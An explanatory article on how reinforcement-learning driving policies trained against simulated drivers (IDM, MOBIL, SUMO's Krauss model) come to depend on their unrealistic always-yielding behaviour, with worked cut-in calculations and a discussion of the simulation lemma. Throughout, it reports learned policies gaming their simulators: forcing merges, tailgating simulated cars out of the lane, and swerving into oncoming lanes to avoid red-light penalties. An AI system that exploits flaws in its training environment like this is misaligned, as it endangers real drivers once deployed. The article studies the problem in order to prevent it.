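# Learned driving policies that exploit the simulated human drivers they train against

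## What does it mean to train a driving policy against simulated drivers?

A driving policy is the software in an automated car that decides, several times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheel. Developers often train policies in a traffic simulator, where software called a driver model controls each of the other cars in place of a human. Because the policy improves by practising against these driver models, it adapts to their habits, some of which human drivers do not share.

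Suppose the car that the policy controls, known as the ego vehicle, merges from a ramp onto a motorway at 20 metres per second, 10 metres ahead of a simulated car doing 25. The simulated car brakes at once, so a gentle deceleration of 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. The training program rewards the policy for the time saved by not waiting for a longer gap, and after enough repetitions the policy takes such gaps routinely. If the following car instead had a human driver who needed one second to notice and reach the brake, and the ego vehicle held its speed, half the gap would be gone before braking began and the required deceleration would double. With a delay of a second and a half, the required deceleration would quadruple to 5 m/s², which is hard braking, and after two seconds the cars would touch.

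### Learning from reward and learning from recordings

A driving policy is a function that maps what the car observes to what it does. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a fairly typical set-up to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Ten times per simulated second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects and the positions of up to 200 pieces of road. It then outputs one steering angle and one acceleration between −4 and +4 m/s². Each run, or episode, lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds.

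The reward is a number that the simulator returns after every step. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint reached along the route and subtract a penalty for hitting another vehicle. The penalty grows with speed. At its highest setting, a crash at 20 metres per second subtracts 3 points, which cancels the reward for twelve waypoints. Smaller terms cover red lights, harsh acceleration and position in the lane.

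Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so at ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

The reward depends on what happens, regardless of who caused it. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple reward of minus one for a collision, minus one for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. The ego vehicle scores zero if it brakes in time, but also if it fails to brake and the other car stops instead.

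Imitation learning starts from recordings of human driving. In its most common form, behaviour cloning, the program adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as minimising the average difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. Because behaviour cloning does not train the policy to seek reward, it does not push the policy towards the weak points of a driver model. But a cloned policy is prone to drift, in which small errors accumulate and carry the car into situations that the recordings do not contain (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it lets the policy practise recovering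 from its own mistakes.

The same search for reward also produces behaviour that no designer wanted. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, and the policy learned to go round it by swinging into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. The flaw in this case was in the map, but a policy can find flaws in a driver model in the same way.

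### Why the practice happens in simulation

A policy at the start of reinforcement learning drives more or less at random, and it has to crash many times before the penalty for crashing has any effect. On public roads those crashes would be real. Training also requires far too much driving to do on roads. One of the Tartu policies trained on 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gigaflow, a larger system, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. A motorist who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would need more than a hundred thousand years to cover that distance. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that researchers have applied reinforcement learning to real cars, but most of the work depends on simulators.

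Six of these simulators come up repeatedly in the research. The smallest is highway-env, an open-source package for simple highway scenes. By default, its other cars set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that uses a car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. According to Farama's documentation, IDM is paired with MOBIL, a lane-change rule that weighs a driver's own gain against the braking it causes others. The package includes a merging exercise, but the ego vehicle starts on the main road, where it has to keep up its speed while making room for cars coming off the ramp, according to Farama's *Merge* page.

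SUMO simulates traffic vehicle by vehicle, and CARLA also renders photorealistic streets for systems that drive from camera images. Rahmani and colleagues report that the other vehicles in both simulators typically follow simple rules or repeat recorded trajectories. nuPlan is a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Waymax, from researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind, starts its scenes from nine-second recordings of real traffic and runs on the chips used for machine learning. PufferDrive uses similar recordings and is built for speed. It ran at 390,000 steps per second on one graphics card in the experiments in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

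### Three ways to move the other cars

Every driving simulator needs a method for controlling the rest of the traffic, and that method determines what the policy can learn about other drivers.

Log replay is the simplest option. The other cars repeat the trajectories that real vehicles followed in a recording, and they do not react to the ego vehicle. The scene is almost perfectly realistic as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded driver did, but it stops making sense once the ego vehicle does anything else. In the ramp example, the follower would continue at 25 metres per second and drive through the back of the ego vehicle. A policy trained this way learns that other cars never make room in response to its actions, so it has to prevent every collision itself. It is also penalised for collisions that a real driver would have prevented, such as being hit from behind because it travelled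 slightly slower than the recorded car. If someone opened a gap for the original driver, the same gap opens at the same time for the ego vehicle, however it behaves.

Rule-based reactive agents are simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle according to a fixed formula, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In nuPlan they start from recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane at a speed set by IDM. In Waymax they keep to the recorded path and adjust only their speed along it. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that reactive agents reduce false collisions and let a scene play out for longer. They left nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists on replay because these road users are, in their view, often uncooperative and hard to model. With reactive agents, the ramp follower brakes every time, so the policy learns that other cars will resolve a conflict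 if it does not.

Learned traffic agents are reactive too, but their behaviour comes from fitting a neural network to recorded human driving. SMART, which Distelzweig and colleagues include in their benchmark, divides movement into a vocabulary of half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every vehicle in the scene at once, much as a language model predicts the next word. A policy trained against a good model like this should learn that drivers make room about as often as the recorded drivers did, in situations that resemble the recordings. But a policy in training also tries many things that human drivers rarely do, and the recordings contain few examples of how other drivers respond to them.

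Developers can also have copies of the policy drive the other cars, which is called self-play. PufferDrive supports both self-play and replay, and *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* uses both. In its main test, the policy controls all 32 road users in a scene, while in its transfer tests the policy controls only the ego vehicle and the rest are replayed.

### Reliance, forcing and ordinary assertiveness

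An exploit here is behaviour that scores well only because the driver model is unrealistic in some way. For example, if the simulated drivers always yield, a policy can raise its score by omitting actions that real traffic would require, or by adding actions that work only because the other drivers yield.

A policy can exploit simulated drivers by relying on them to yield. When the ego vehicle and another car approach the same patch of road, the other car stops, so the policy is never penalized for failing to brake. Over thousands of episodes, it gets no practice in avoiding collisions. Such a policy may not look aggressive. Fu and colleagues found that a policy they had trained among IDM cars crashed far more often among replayed cars. They suggested that the policy had less incentive to learn avoidance because the IDM cars stop for the ego vehicle.

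A forcing manoeuvre is a cut-in, merge or crossing that is safe only if another driver brakes or moves aside. The ramp merge is one example, in which the policy has learned to make other drivers give way.

Researchers need different evidence to show reliance and forcing. A jump in collisions when the other cars stop reacting fits reliance well, but it is weak evidence of forcing, because a replayed car will also hit an ego vehicle that is merely slow or hesitant. To establish forcing, researchers have to check who entered whose path and how hard the other driver had to brake. Published results include collision counts more often than these details.

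Forcing can also resemble acceptable assertive driving. Human drivers take gaps all the time, expecting others to adjust. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes automated cars that treat people as obstacles to keep clear of, and so never manage to merge onto a highway or get stuck at four-way stops. Assertiveness is justified when real drivers would make room without braking hard and the ego vehicle can still abandon the manoeuvre if one of them does not.

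A simple calculation can distinguish a fault in the driver model from a fault in the reward. Suppose that taking a gap adds *b* to the policy's reward, that a crash subtracts *c*, and that the follower makes room with probability *p*. On average, the gap is worth taking when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). In a simulator where *p* is 1, every gap is worth taking, however large the crash penalty. With lifelike drivers the penalty matters, but it has to be large enough. If *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 1, the threshold is about 91%, so the policy will take the gap even where one follower in twelve would fail to brake. A better driver model would not fix this, because the fault would be in the reward.

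### Planning around other people's reactions

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that is assertive by design. It models the nearby human driver as pursuing a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the lane edges and to other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from demonstrations of their behaviour. For each plan *a* the car might follow, the model computes *h*(*a*), the response that would earn the driver the most reward if the car's plan were fixed. The car chooses the *a* that maximises its own reward given *h*(*a*), carries out the first step, observes what the driver actually did, and plans again. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader-follower game,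 with the car leading. Without being programmed to perform particular manoeuvres, the planner merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. A user study in a driving simulator suggested that people did respond in the intended direction.

This method made safety depend on the quality of the driver model. A planner that keeps clear of everyone can use a crude forecast of what they will do, though it will be slow, but a planner that merges because the predicted response *h*(*a*) includes braking is relying on the other driver to brake. The model assumes that this driver knows the car's plan, has the reward inferred from the demonstrations and responds optimally. A driver looking at a phone meets none of these conditions. Replanning at every step gives some protection, as long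 as there is still room to abandon the merge.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator creates the same dependence. The simulator's driver model replaces *h*, and trial and error replaces the explicit calculation. But Sadigh and colleagues' car uses its model while it drives, so an engineer can inspect the model or swap in a better one. A trained policy's assumptions about other drivers are built into the weights of its network, and correcting a wrong one generally means training the policy again.

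## Why do simulated drivers give way so reliably?

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which controls the other cars in many of these simulators, comes from research on traffic jams. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it to reproduce congestion that road detectors had recorded near junctions, lane closures and hills on German motorways. They modelled a single lane, without lane changes, and listed as one of the model's advantages that it "behaves accident-free".

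Studies of congestion can sensibly assume that drivers never crash. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, wrote that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who are "programmed to avoid collisions". Simulated cars do sometimes collide, because of numerical instability or because a collision is physically unavoidable, but in their view these collisions can't be used to explain or predict real ones. A model of traffic safety would have to describe how people perceive and react, including their weak points, and they knew of no general model that did. Developers have since used a formula built to study congestion to teach driving policies to avoid collisions.

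### The formula

At every step of the simulation, IDM sets a car's acceleration as follows:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²]

*D* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

- *v* is the car's speed, and Δ*v* is how much faster it is going than the car ahead.
- *s* is the actual gap between the two bumpers, and *D* is the gap the driver wants at that moment.
- *v*₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
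- *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, and *b* is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.
- *T* is the time gap the driver likes to keep, in seconds, and *s*₀ is the distance the driver leaves when traffic is standing still.

On an empty road the last term is zero, and the car accelerates at *a* from a standstill and more gently as it nears *v*₀. Behind another car, the squared ratio of desired to actual gap dominates. It is 4 if the gap is half of what the driver wants, and 100 if the gap is a tenth. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the braking grows without limit. Treiber and colleagues compare this to the repulsion between electric charges.

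The desired gap has three parts. The first, the standstill distance *s*₀, matters only at low speed. The second, *vT*, is the ordinary following distance, which is 37.5 metres at 25 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The third grows with the closing speed. If the car is approaching a stationary obstacle, Δ*v* equals *v*, and the braking term without the first two parts simplifies to (*v*²/2*s*)²/*b*. Here *v*²/2*s* is the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. IDM squares this necessary deceleration and divides it by the comfortable deceleration, *b*.

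With *b* at 2 m/s², a driver who needs 1 m/s² to stop in time therefore brakes at only 0.5, and a driver who needs 4 brakes at 8. The first driver leaves some of the braking for later, and the second brakes twice as hard as necessary until the situation is under control. Both drivers' deceleration approaches *b* as they slow. Treiber and colleagues write that drivers "overreact in emergency situations", and they credit this with making the model collision-free.

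### A cut-in, step by step

The overreaction is easiest to see in a cut-in. Suppose a simulated follower is driving at 25 m/s when the ego vehicle enters the follower's lane 12 metres ahead at 20 m/s and holds that speed. The follower has a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s², comfortable braking of 2 m/s², a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill distance of 2 metres and a desired speed of 30 m/s.

The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the desired gap is

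*D* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + (25 × 5) / (2√3) = 2 + 37.5 + 36.1 = 75.6 metres.

The actual gap is 12 metres, which makes the ratio 6.3 and its square 39.7. The acceleration is then

1.5 × [1 − (25/30)⁴ − 39.7] = 1.5 × [1 − 0.48 − 39.7] ≈ −59 m/s².

That is about six times the acceleration of gravity, which is harder than any road car can brake and far more than the situation requires. To lose 5 m/s within 12 metres of closing distance, the follower needs a deceleration of 5²/(2 × 12), or about 1.04 m/s². Most of the excess arises because the following distance is too short. If the ego vehicle had entered at 25 m/s, so that the gap was not closing, the formula would still give about 15 m/s².

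The model's developers treated this as a defect. In *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) point out that IDM describes a single lane, where gaps change smoothly, whereas a lane change can suddenly cut a gap to a fraction of its size. They simulated a car merging 10 metres ahead of another, with both travelling at 80 km/h. The IDM follower braked at 8 m/s², which the researchers considered the physical limit. They argue that human drivers would regard the situation as only mildly critical, because they trust the driver ahead not to make an emergency stop for no reason.

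If the simulator applies the formula unmodified, the follower in the worked example eliminates the whole speed difference in less than a tenth of a second, and its gap shrinks by about 20 centimetres. A simulator can prevent this by clipping the braking, which means setting a maximum and reducing any larger value to it. A plausible maximum is 6 m/s². Fu and colleagues use that figure in Waymax to flag accelerations as infeasible, after finding that it was roughly the largest their recorded vehicles reached.

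Clipping makes little difference to the outcome. Braking at 6 m/s², the follower needs 5/6 of a second to match the ego vehicle's speed. In that time the gap shrinks by 5²/(2 × 6), or 2.1 metres, which leaves 9.9 metres. The follower avoids the crash easily because it starts braking at the instant of the cut-in.

A person driving the following car might brake just as hard but start later. The gap then closes by 5 metres for every second of delay, and by another 2.1 metres during the braking. The closest approach is 4.9 metres with a one-second delay and 2.4 metres with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The cars touch if the delay exceeds (12 − 2.1)/5, or about 2.0 seconds. Just beyond that point they bump at about 1 m/s, but a driver who has still not braked after 2.4 seconds hits the ego vehicle at the full 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

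By the same calculation, the smallest gap the ego vehicle can take without being hit is 2.1 metres in front of the clipped IDM car, 7.1 metres in front of a person who takes one second to respond, and 12.1 metres in front of one who takes two. Training only against the IDM car gives a policy no incentive to leave the larger gaps.

At higher closing speeds, even an attentive person may be too slow. In a second simulation by Kesting and colleagues, a car doing 80 km/h merges 10 metres ahead of one doing 110 km/h. With braking limited to 8 m/s², the IDM follower avoids the crash with 5.5 metres to spare. At that closing speed, a delay of about 0.7 seconds would use up the margin. In their 2008 survey, the same three researchers put human reaction time at about one second.

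Clipping removes the guarantee against collisions. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² immediately after the cut-in and stops in 33 metres. Including the original gap, the follower has 45 metres to stop, but it is travelling at 25 m/s and needs 52 metres at the same deceleration. It hits the ego vehicle even though it reacts instantly, whereas an unclipped follower would brake harder and stop in time. A policy that trains among clipped cars can therefore learn that cutting in and then braking is dangerous. It will not learn that cutting in is dangerous on its own, because in its simulator that is safe.

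### No delay and no distraction

The basic model contains no reaction time. The time gap *T* only sets how far back the driver likes to stay, though it is easy to mistake for a reaction time because both are about a second long. Kesting and colleagues note that an IDM car is safe even with *T* set to zero. The only delay comes from the interval between updates, typically 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for IDM. They mention in a footnote that a developer could lengthen this interval to imitate a human delay.

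The simulated driver also never looks at a mirror or a phone and never misjudges how fast the car ahead is going, because the formula receives the exact gap and closing speed at each update. Leaving out these lapses does little harm in ordinary following, since a person watching the traffic can anticipate most of what the car ahead will do, but a sudden cut-in is much harder to anticipate.

Changing the driver's temperament does not help much. Kesting and colleagues propose settings for normal, timid and aggressive drivers in their 2008 survey. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each in the same cut-in, with the follower at 25 m/s and the ego vehicle 12 metres ahead at 20 m/s.

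| Driver | Desired speed | Time gap | Standstill distance | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking | Braking in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 86 m/s² |
| Normal | 120 km/h | 1.5 s | 2 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 56 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 140 km/h | 1.0 s | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 35 m/s² |

The aggressive driver follows more closely and brakes later in normal traffic, but in the cut-in the formula still gives a deceleration several times greater than a car can achieve. The simulator limits braking to 6 m/s², so all three drivers respond identically. Even if every IDM driver in a simulator is "aggressive", they will therefore all make room.

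More realistic braking does not solve the problem either. The 2009 paper by Kesting and colleagues corrects the overreaction by also calculating how hard the follower would have to brake if the car ahead kept its current acceleration. Where IDM gives a far higher figure, the corrected model mostly disregards IDM's figure. In the worked cut-in, this reduces the initial braking from 59 m/s² to about 3.6 m/s², which is firm but believable. But the corrected model still assumes zero reaction time, and its developers required it to remain essentially crash-free. The simulated drivers would therefore give way to a policy trained against them just as dependably. The exploit might even be harder to spot, since someone watching the simulation would no longer see cars brake impossibly hard.

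Kesting and colleagues designed the corrected model to control real cars through adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a set distance from the car ahead. They report that test vehicles have run an extended version. Traits such as exact measurement and immediate response are desirable in such a system, but they make IDM a poor imitation of a distracted person.

### What MOBIL adds

IDM controls only speed. Simulators where the other cars also change lanes often use MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"). Before a simulated driver changes lane, MOBIL uses the car-following formula to calculate how each affected car would accelerate after the change, then applies two tests.

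The first is a safety criterion:

acceleration of the new follower after the change ≥ −*b*_safe

The new follower is the car that would end up behind the lane-changer, and Kesting and colleagues set the limit *b*_safe at about 4 m/s². When the new follower is the ego vehicle, this limit protects it from sharp cut-ins. With the parameters of the worked example, a simulated driver doing 20 m/s would move in front of an ego vehicle doing 25 m/s only if the gap were at least 42 metres. The ego vehicle has no such restriction and took a gap of 12 metres. The policy therefore gets no training in responding to cut-ins as close as its own.

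The criterion assumes that the ego vehicle will brake as an IDM car would. It cannot prevent a crash if the policy fails to slow down at all, so the learner still has to handle gentle lane changes.

The second test weighs the driver's own gain against the effect on others:

own gain + *p* × (gain of the old follower + gain of the new follower) > threshold

Each gain is a change in acceleration, and a loss counts as negative. The politeness factor *p* is 0 for a driver who ignores everyone else and 1 for a driver who gives other drivers' gains the same weight as their own. It is commonly between 0 and 0.5. The threshold, commonly about 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for trivial benefits.

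A polite driver will not pull out for a small advantage if this would hold up the ego vehicle. Politeness also gives the ego vehicle a way to clear its lane. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009) describes as a feature the ability of a "pushy" driver to induce a slower driver ahead to move over. This happens because the driver ahead counts the old follower's gain, weighted by *p*, when deciding whether to change lanes. Suppose that the ego vehicle is 40 metres behind a simulated car, both are doing 25 m/s, and the road beyond is clear. By the IDM formula with the earlier parameters, the ego vehicle would gain about 1.5 m/s² if the other car left the lane. With *p* at 0.2, that adds 0.3 to the other driver's sum, just enough to pass the threshold if nothing else changes. If the ego vehicle closes up to 15 metres, the gain rises to 10.4 m/s² and the contribution to 2.1. The simulated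 driver would then move over even if this slowed its own progress considerably.

The simulated drivers move over for a tailgater according to a formula in which halving the distance quadruples the pressure. A learner can discover this by trial and error, and a reward for speed encourages it to do so. Real drivers sometimes move over for a tailgater too, but they do not follow such a formula, and some of them slow down instead.

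### SUMO's default driver

*SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model* recounts the development of SUMO's default car-following rule, an older formula by Stefan Krauß. It limits each car's speed at the next step to a safe value, calculated from the distance the car would need to brake at a given deceleration. Treiber and colleagues describe the original version as stochastic and accident-free. The model prevents collisions differently from IDM, by keeping cars from speeds at which they could not stop comfortably, but the car behind a learner is just as dependable at avoiding a crash.

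The settings matter more here than the formula. According to SUMO's documentation, the default deceleration for passenger cars is 4.5 m/s², which is a hard limit for the Krauß model and a looser one for IDM. The user sets the drivers' reaction time through the length of the simulation step and the interval between a car's decisions. If the user makes the desired time gap shorter than the reaction time, cars can brake hard or even collide. Users can therefore easily create drivers who do not always stop in time, but they have to choose to do so.

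A cut-in can also leave the following car too little room to avoid a collision by braking at 4.5 m/s². How the car responds then depends partly on how the program calculates motion. According to a comment in SUMO's source code, the Krauß car can immediately brake at any rate under one of the two update methods, but not under the other. Two studies that both report training "in SUMO" may therefore have used followers with different braking abilities.

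### Where the simulated cars do not yield

All of this applies once a follower treats the ego vehicle as the car ahead. Simulators differ in when that happens and in what else a simulated car can do.

Waymax's IDM cars cannot leave their recorded path, so they cannot steer round an obstacle. Fu and colleagues show an example in which four IDM cars brake to avoid a car that has stopped short of an intersection. IDM cars also change lane wherever the recorded driver did, even if the ego vehicle's behaviour has removed the reason for it.

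nuPlan's IDM cars do not perceive vehicles in adjacent lanes, according to Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*. If the ego vehicle signals its intention by edging towards the next lane, the car there carries on as before. If the ego vehicle merges anyway, the other car finds a vehicle in front of it and brakes too hard. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit this passivity by driving aggressively.

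Human drivers often negotiate a merge before entering the lane, a stage that nuPlan leaves out. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who nudges towards the adjacent lane to persuade the car behind to yield. nuPlan's IDM cars don't respond to a nudge, but they make a gap at once for a policy that simply enters the lane. Training among them would therefore reward forcing a merge and discourage the more considerate approach, even if the designer of the reward had no preference between the two.

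The same researchers report that a forecast in which every car keeps its current speed and direction predicts the behaviour of IDM cars much more accurately than a neural network trained to predict human driving. One would expect this of cars that ignore their neighbours. However, the forecasts cover only the next tenth of a second, and over that time the simple forecast was also more accurate for learned traffic agents, though by a smaller margin.

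At junctions, IDM cars can fail to give way. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which an IDM car follows its centreline into the ego vehicle's path, because the ego vehicle is crossing its route rather than driving ahead of it in the lane. Another car, coming from the right, always takes the right of way and does not respond to the ego vehicle. In the same scene, learned traffic agents adjust their turn or give way.

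Peng and colleagues also counted collisions in eight-second simulations of difficult nuPlan scenes, with the same learned planner driving the ego vehicle throughout. The IDM cars hit one another in 0.17% of cases, compared with 0.40% for log replay. But the ego vehicle and other cars collided more often with IDM (2.33%) than with log replay (1.53%) or the new learned agents (1.45%). Peng and colleagues attribute the higher figure to late reactions by cars that respond only to the vehicle in front. The count does not separate collisions by fault, and the planner may have done well among replayed cars partly because it drove much as the recorded driver had.

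In nuPlan, the same driver model thus makes a car brake harder than any person could when a policy has entered its lane, but may not make it brake at all when the policy is about to cross its path. A policy that learns from both reactions has good reason to be careful at junctions and very little reason to be careful when it changes lane.

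## How does a learning policy come to depend on that yielding?

Driving among other people is a game in the mathematical sense, because each driver's best action depends on what the others do. The usual model is a stochastic game, which has a state (the position and speed of every car), a set of actions and a reward for each driver, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted. The ego vehicle generally has no single best policy in such a game, since an action such as creeping forward at a junction may be right among patient drivers but wrong among impatient ones.

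Training against fixed driver models removes this difficulty. If the other drivers' policies never change, their behaviour becomes part of the rule for the next state:

P(next state | state, ego action) = Σ P(others' actions | state) × P(next state | state, all actions)

The sum runs over everything the other drivers might do, which leaves the ego vehicle as the only decision-maker. Its problem is now a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows that the optimal policy for this process is a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against those particular drivers. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use the same reduction and point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search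 for the best response.

A best response to one set of drivers may do badly against another. Lanctot and colleagues observed the same problem in simple grid-world games, where agents trained together overfitted to their partners' policies.

An IDM car is especially easy for a policy to fit. It has only one possible acceleration in any given state, so the learner can treat the follower's braking as a fixed rule of the environment. Human drivers differ in ways that the ego vehicle cannot see, such as whether they are looking at the road. Garrido-Merchán notes that when other agents have hidden internal states, the learner's problem becomes partially observable, so it has to infer part of the state. The best policy may then test the other driver, for example by edging towards the lane and merging only if the car behind slows down. Testing an IDM car would only waste time, because it has no hidden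 state to discover.

### The break-even point

Forcing a gap gains the policy an average of (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *C* per attempt where, as before, *g* is the reward for taking the gap, *C* is the penalty for a crash and *q* is the chance that the follower fails to brake in time. The average gain is positive when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *C*). If *g* is 1 and *C* is 200, that threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The table gives the average gain for this and two other crash penalties, with *g* still at 1.

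| Chance that the follower fails to brake | *C* = 20 | *C* = 200 | *C* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulator) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.1% | +0.98 | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| 1% | +0.79 | −1.01 | −19.01 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −9.05 | −99.05 |

With a 200-point collision penalty, a manoeuvre that always gains one point in the simulator would lose an average of about one point per attempt on real roads if 1% of following drivers failed to brake.

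Reinforcement learning produces forcing without estimating *q*. An untrained policy sometimes moves into a small gap by accident. The follower brakes, the episode scores one point more than waiting would have, and the training program makes the manoeuvre slightly more likely. If the followers always brake, every repetition reinforces it further. If one follower in a hundred failed to brake, occasional losses of 200 points would eventually outweigh the gains, but only after enough attempts for failures to occur in training. The chance of no failure in the first hundred attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and until the first crash the manoeuvre appears better than waiting.

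In practice *q* depends on the size of the gap. With IDM followers it is zero for all but the shortest gaps, whereas with human followers it would rise steadily as the gap shrank.

A penalty of 200 may also be small relative to the rest of the reward. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives collisions a weight of 200, but its reward also includes one point per m/s of speed at every step. At the desired speed of 8 m/s, the crash penalty equals the speed reward from only 25 steps. If waiting for a longer gap meant standing still for five steps, *g* would be 40, and on these two terms alone the break-even point would be 40/240, or about 17%.

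A crash can reduce a policy's total reward by preventing it from collecting more, in addition to any explicit penalty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a setting in the simulator GPUDrive that removes a vehicle when it collides but does not penalize it. The vehicle then loses only the chance to reach its goal, and near the end of an episode that loss may be small.

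### Why training finds the errors in a model

No simulator is exact, and small errors might seem harmless. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on the harm. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, and that its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε_T, adding up the differences over all possible next states. According to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the original lemma then states that for any policy:

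|true value − simulated value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, and a policy's value is its expected total discounted reward. Because 1 − γ is squared in the second term, errors in modeling other drivers' behavior can matter much more than errors in modeling the reward when γ is close to 1 and distant rewards count heavily.

Suppose a follower always brakes in simulation but brakes only 99% of the time in reality. The probabilities of braking and of not braking are each wrong by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. If γ is 0.99 and the rewards are exact, the lemma allows an error of up to 99 in a policy's value. The highest value any policy can have is 100, so the guarantee is almost uninformative.

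Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too loose, because it can count more than the whole of the probability as misplaced. They replace it with the smallest bound that always holds:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, this gives a maximum loss of about 50, so a policy worth 100 in simulation could be worth only 50 in reality. That worst case requires the 1% error to matter at every step, and a car that only occasionally forces a gap loses far less. But if the developer compares a policy optimised in the simulator with the best policy for real traffic, the bound on the loss doubles to almost 100, because the simulator may overrate the first policy and underrate the second.

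The lemma only limits the damage, and a separate argument explains why training tends to cause it. Suppose that ten ways of merging are all worth 0 in reality, and that the simulator's score for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each error is zero on average, but training keeps the merge with the highest score. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten has an error of +1, so the merge that training keeps almost always scores 1 despite being worth 0.

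Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They show that, on average, the top score in simulation is at least as high as the best score any policy can really achieve, even if the simulator's errors are unbiased. Their experiments involved balancing a ball and a pendulum, but the argument applies to any choice based on noisy scores. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in policies optimised against a predictive model, and notes that it can occur even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

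A driver model that always brakes is worse to train against than a noisy one, because its errors in cut-ins all favour the policy that takes the smaller gap, rather than cancelling out. More training then makes the policy better at exploiting those errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports a similar hypothesis in robotics, made by Koos and colleagues in 2010, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on things the simulator reproduces poorly.

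### Why average realism gives little protection

Choosing a driver model that behaves like a human nearly all the time may not be enough to prevent this. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial situation that a policy learns to revisit. They propose judging a simulator by the policy that exposes its largest error in value.

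Suppose a driver model is perfect except in close cut-ins, where it always brakes although 1% of human drivers would not. If close cut-ins make up one in 10,000 recorded situations, the model is wrong in one response per million. Almost any test based on averages would rate it excellent. But training against it rewards a policy for making close cut-ins routinely, and on the road each one would carry a 1% risk that the other driver does not brake.

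The recordings come from people who mostly avoid such manoeuvres. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, for models fitted to data, in which the possible error also grows with the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. A policy that forces gaps differs from the recorded drivers in exactly the situations where its safety depends on the model.

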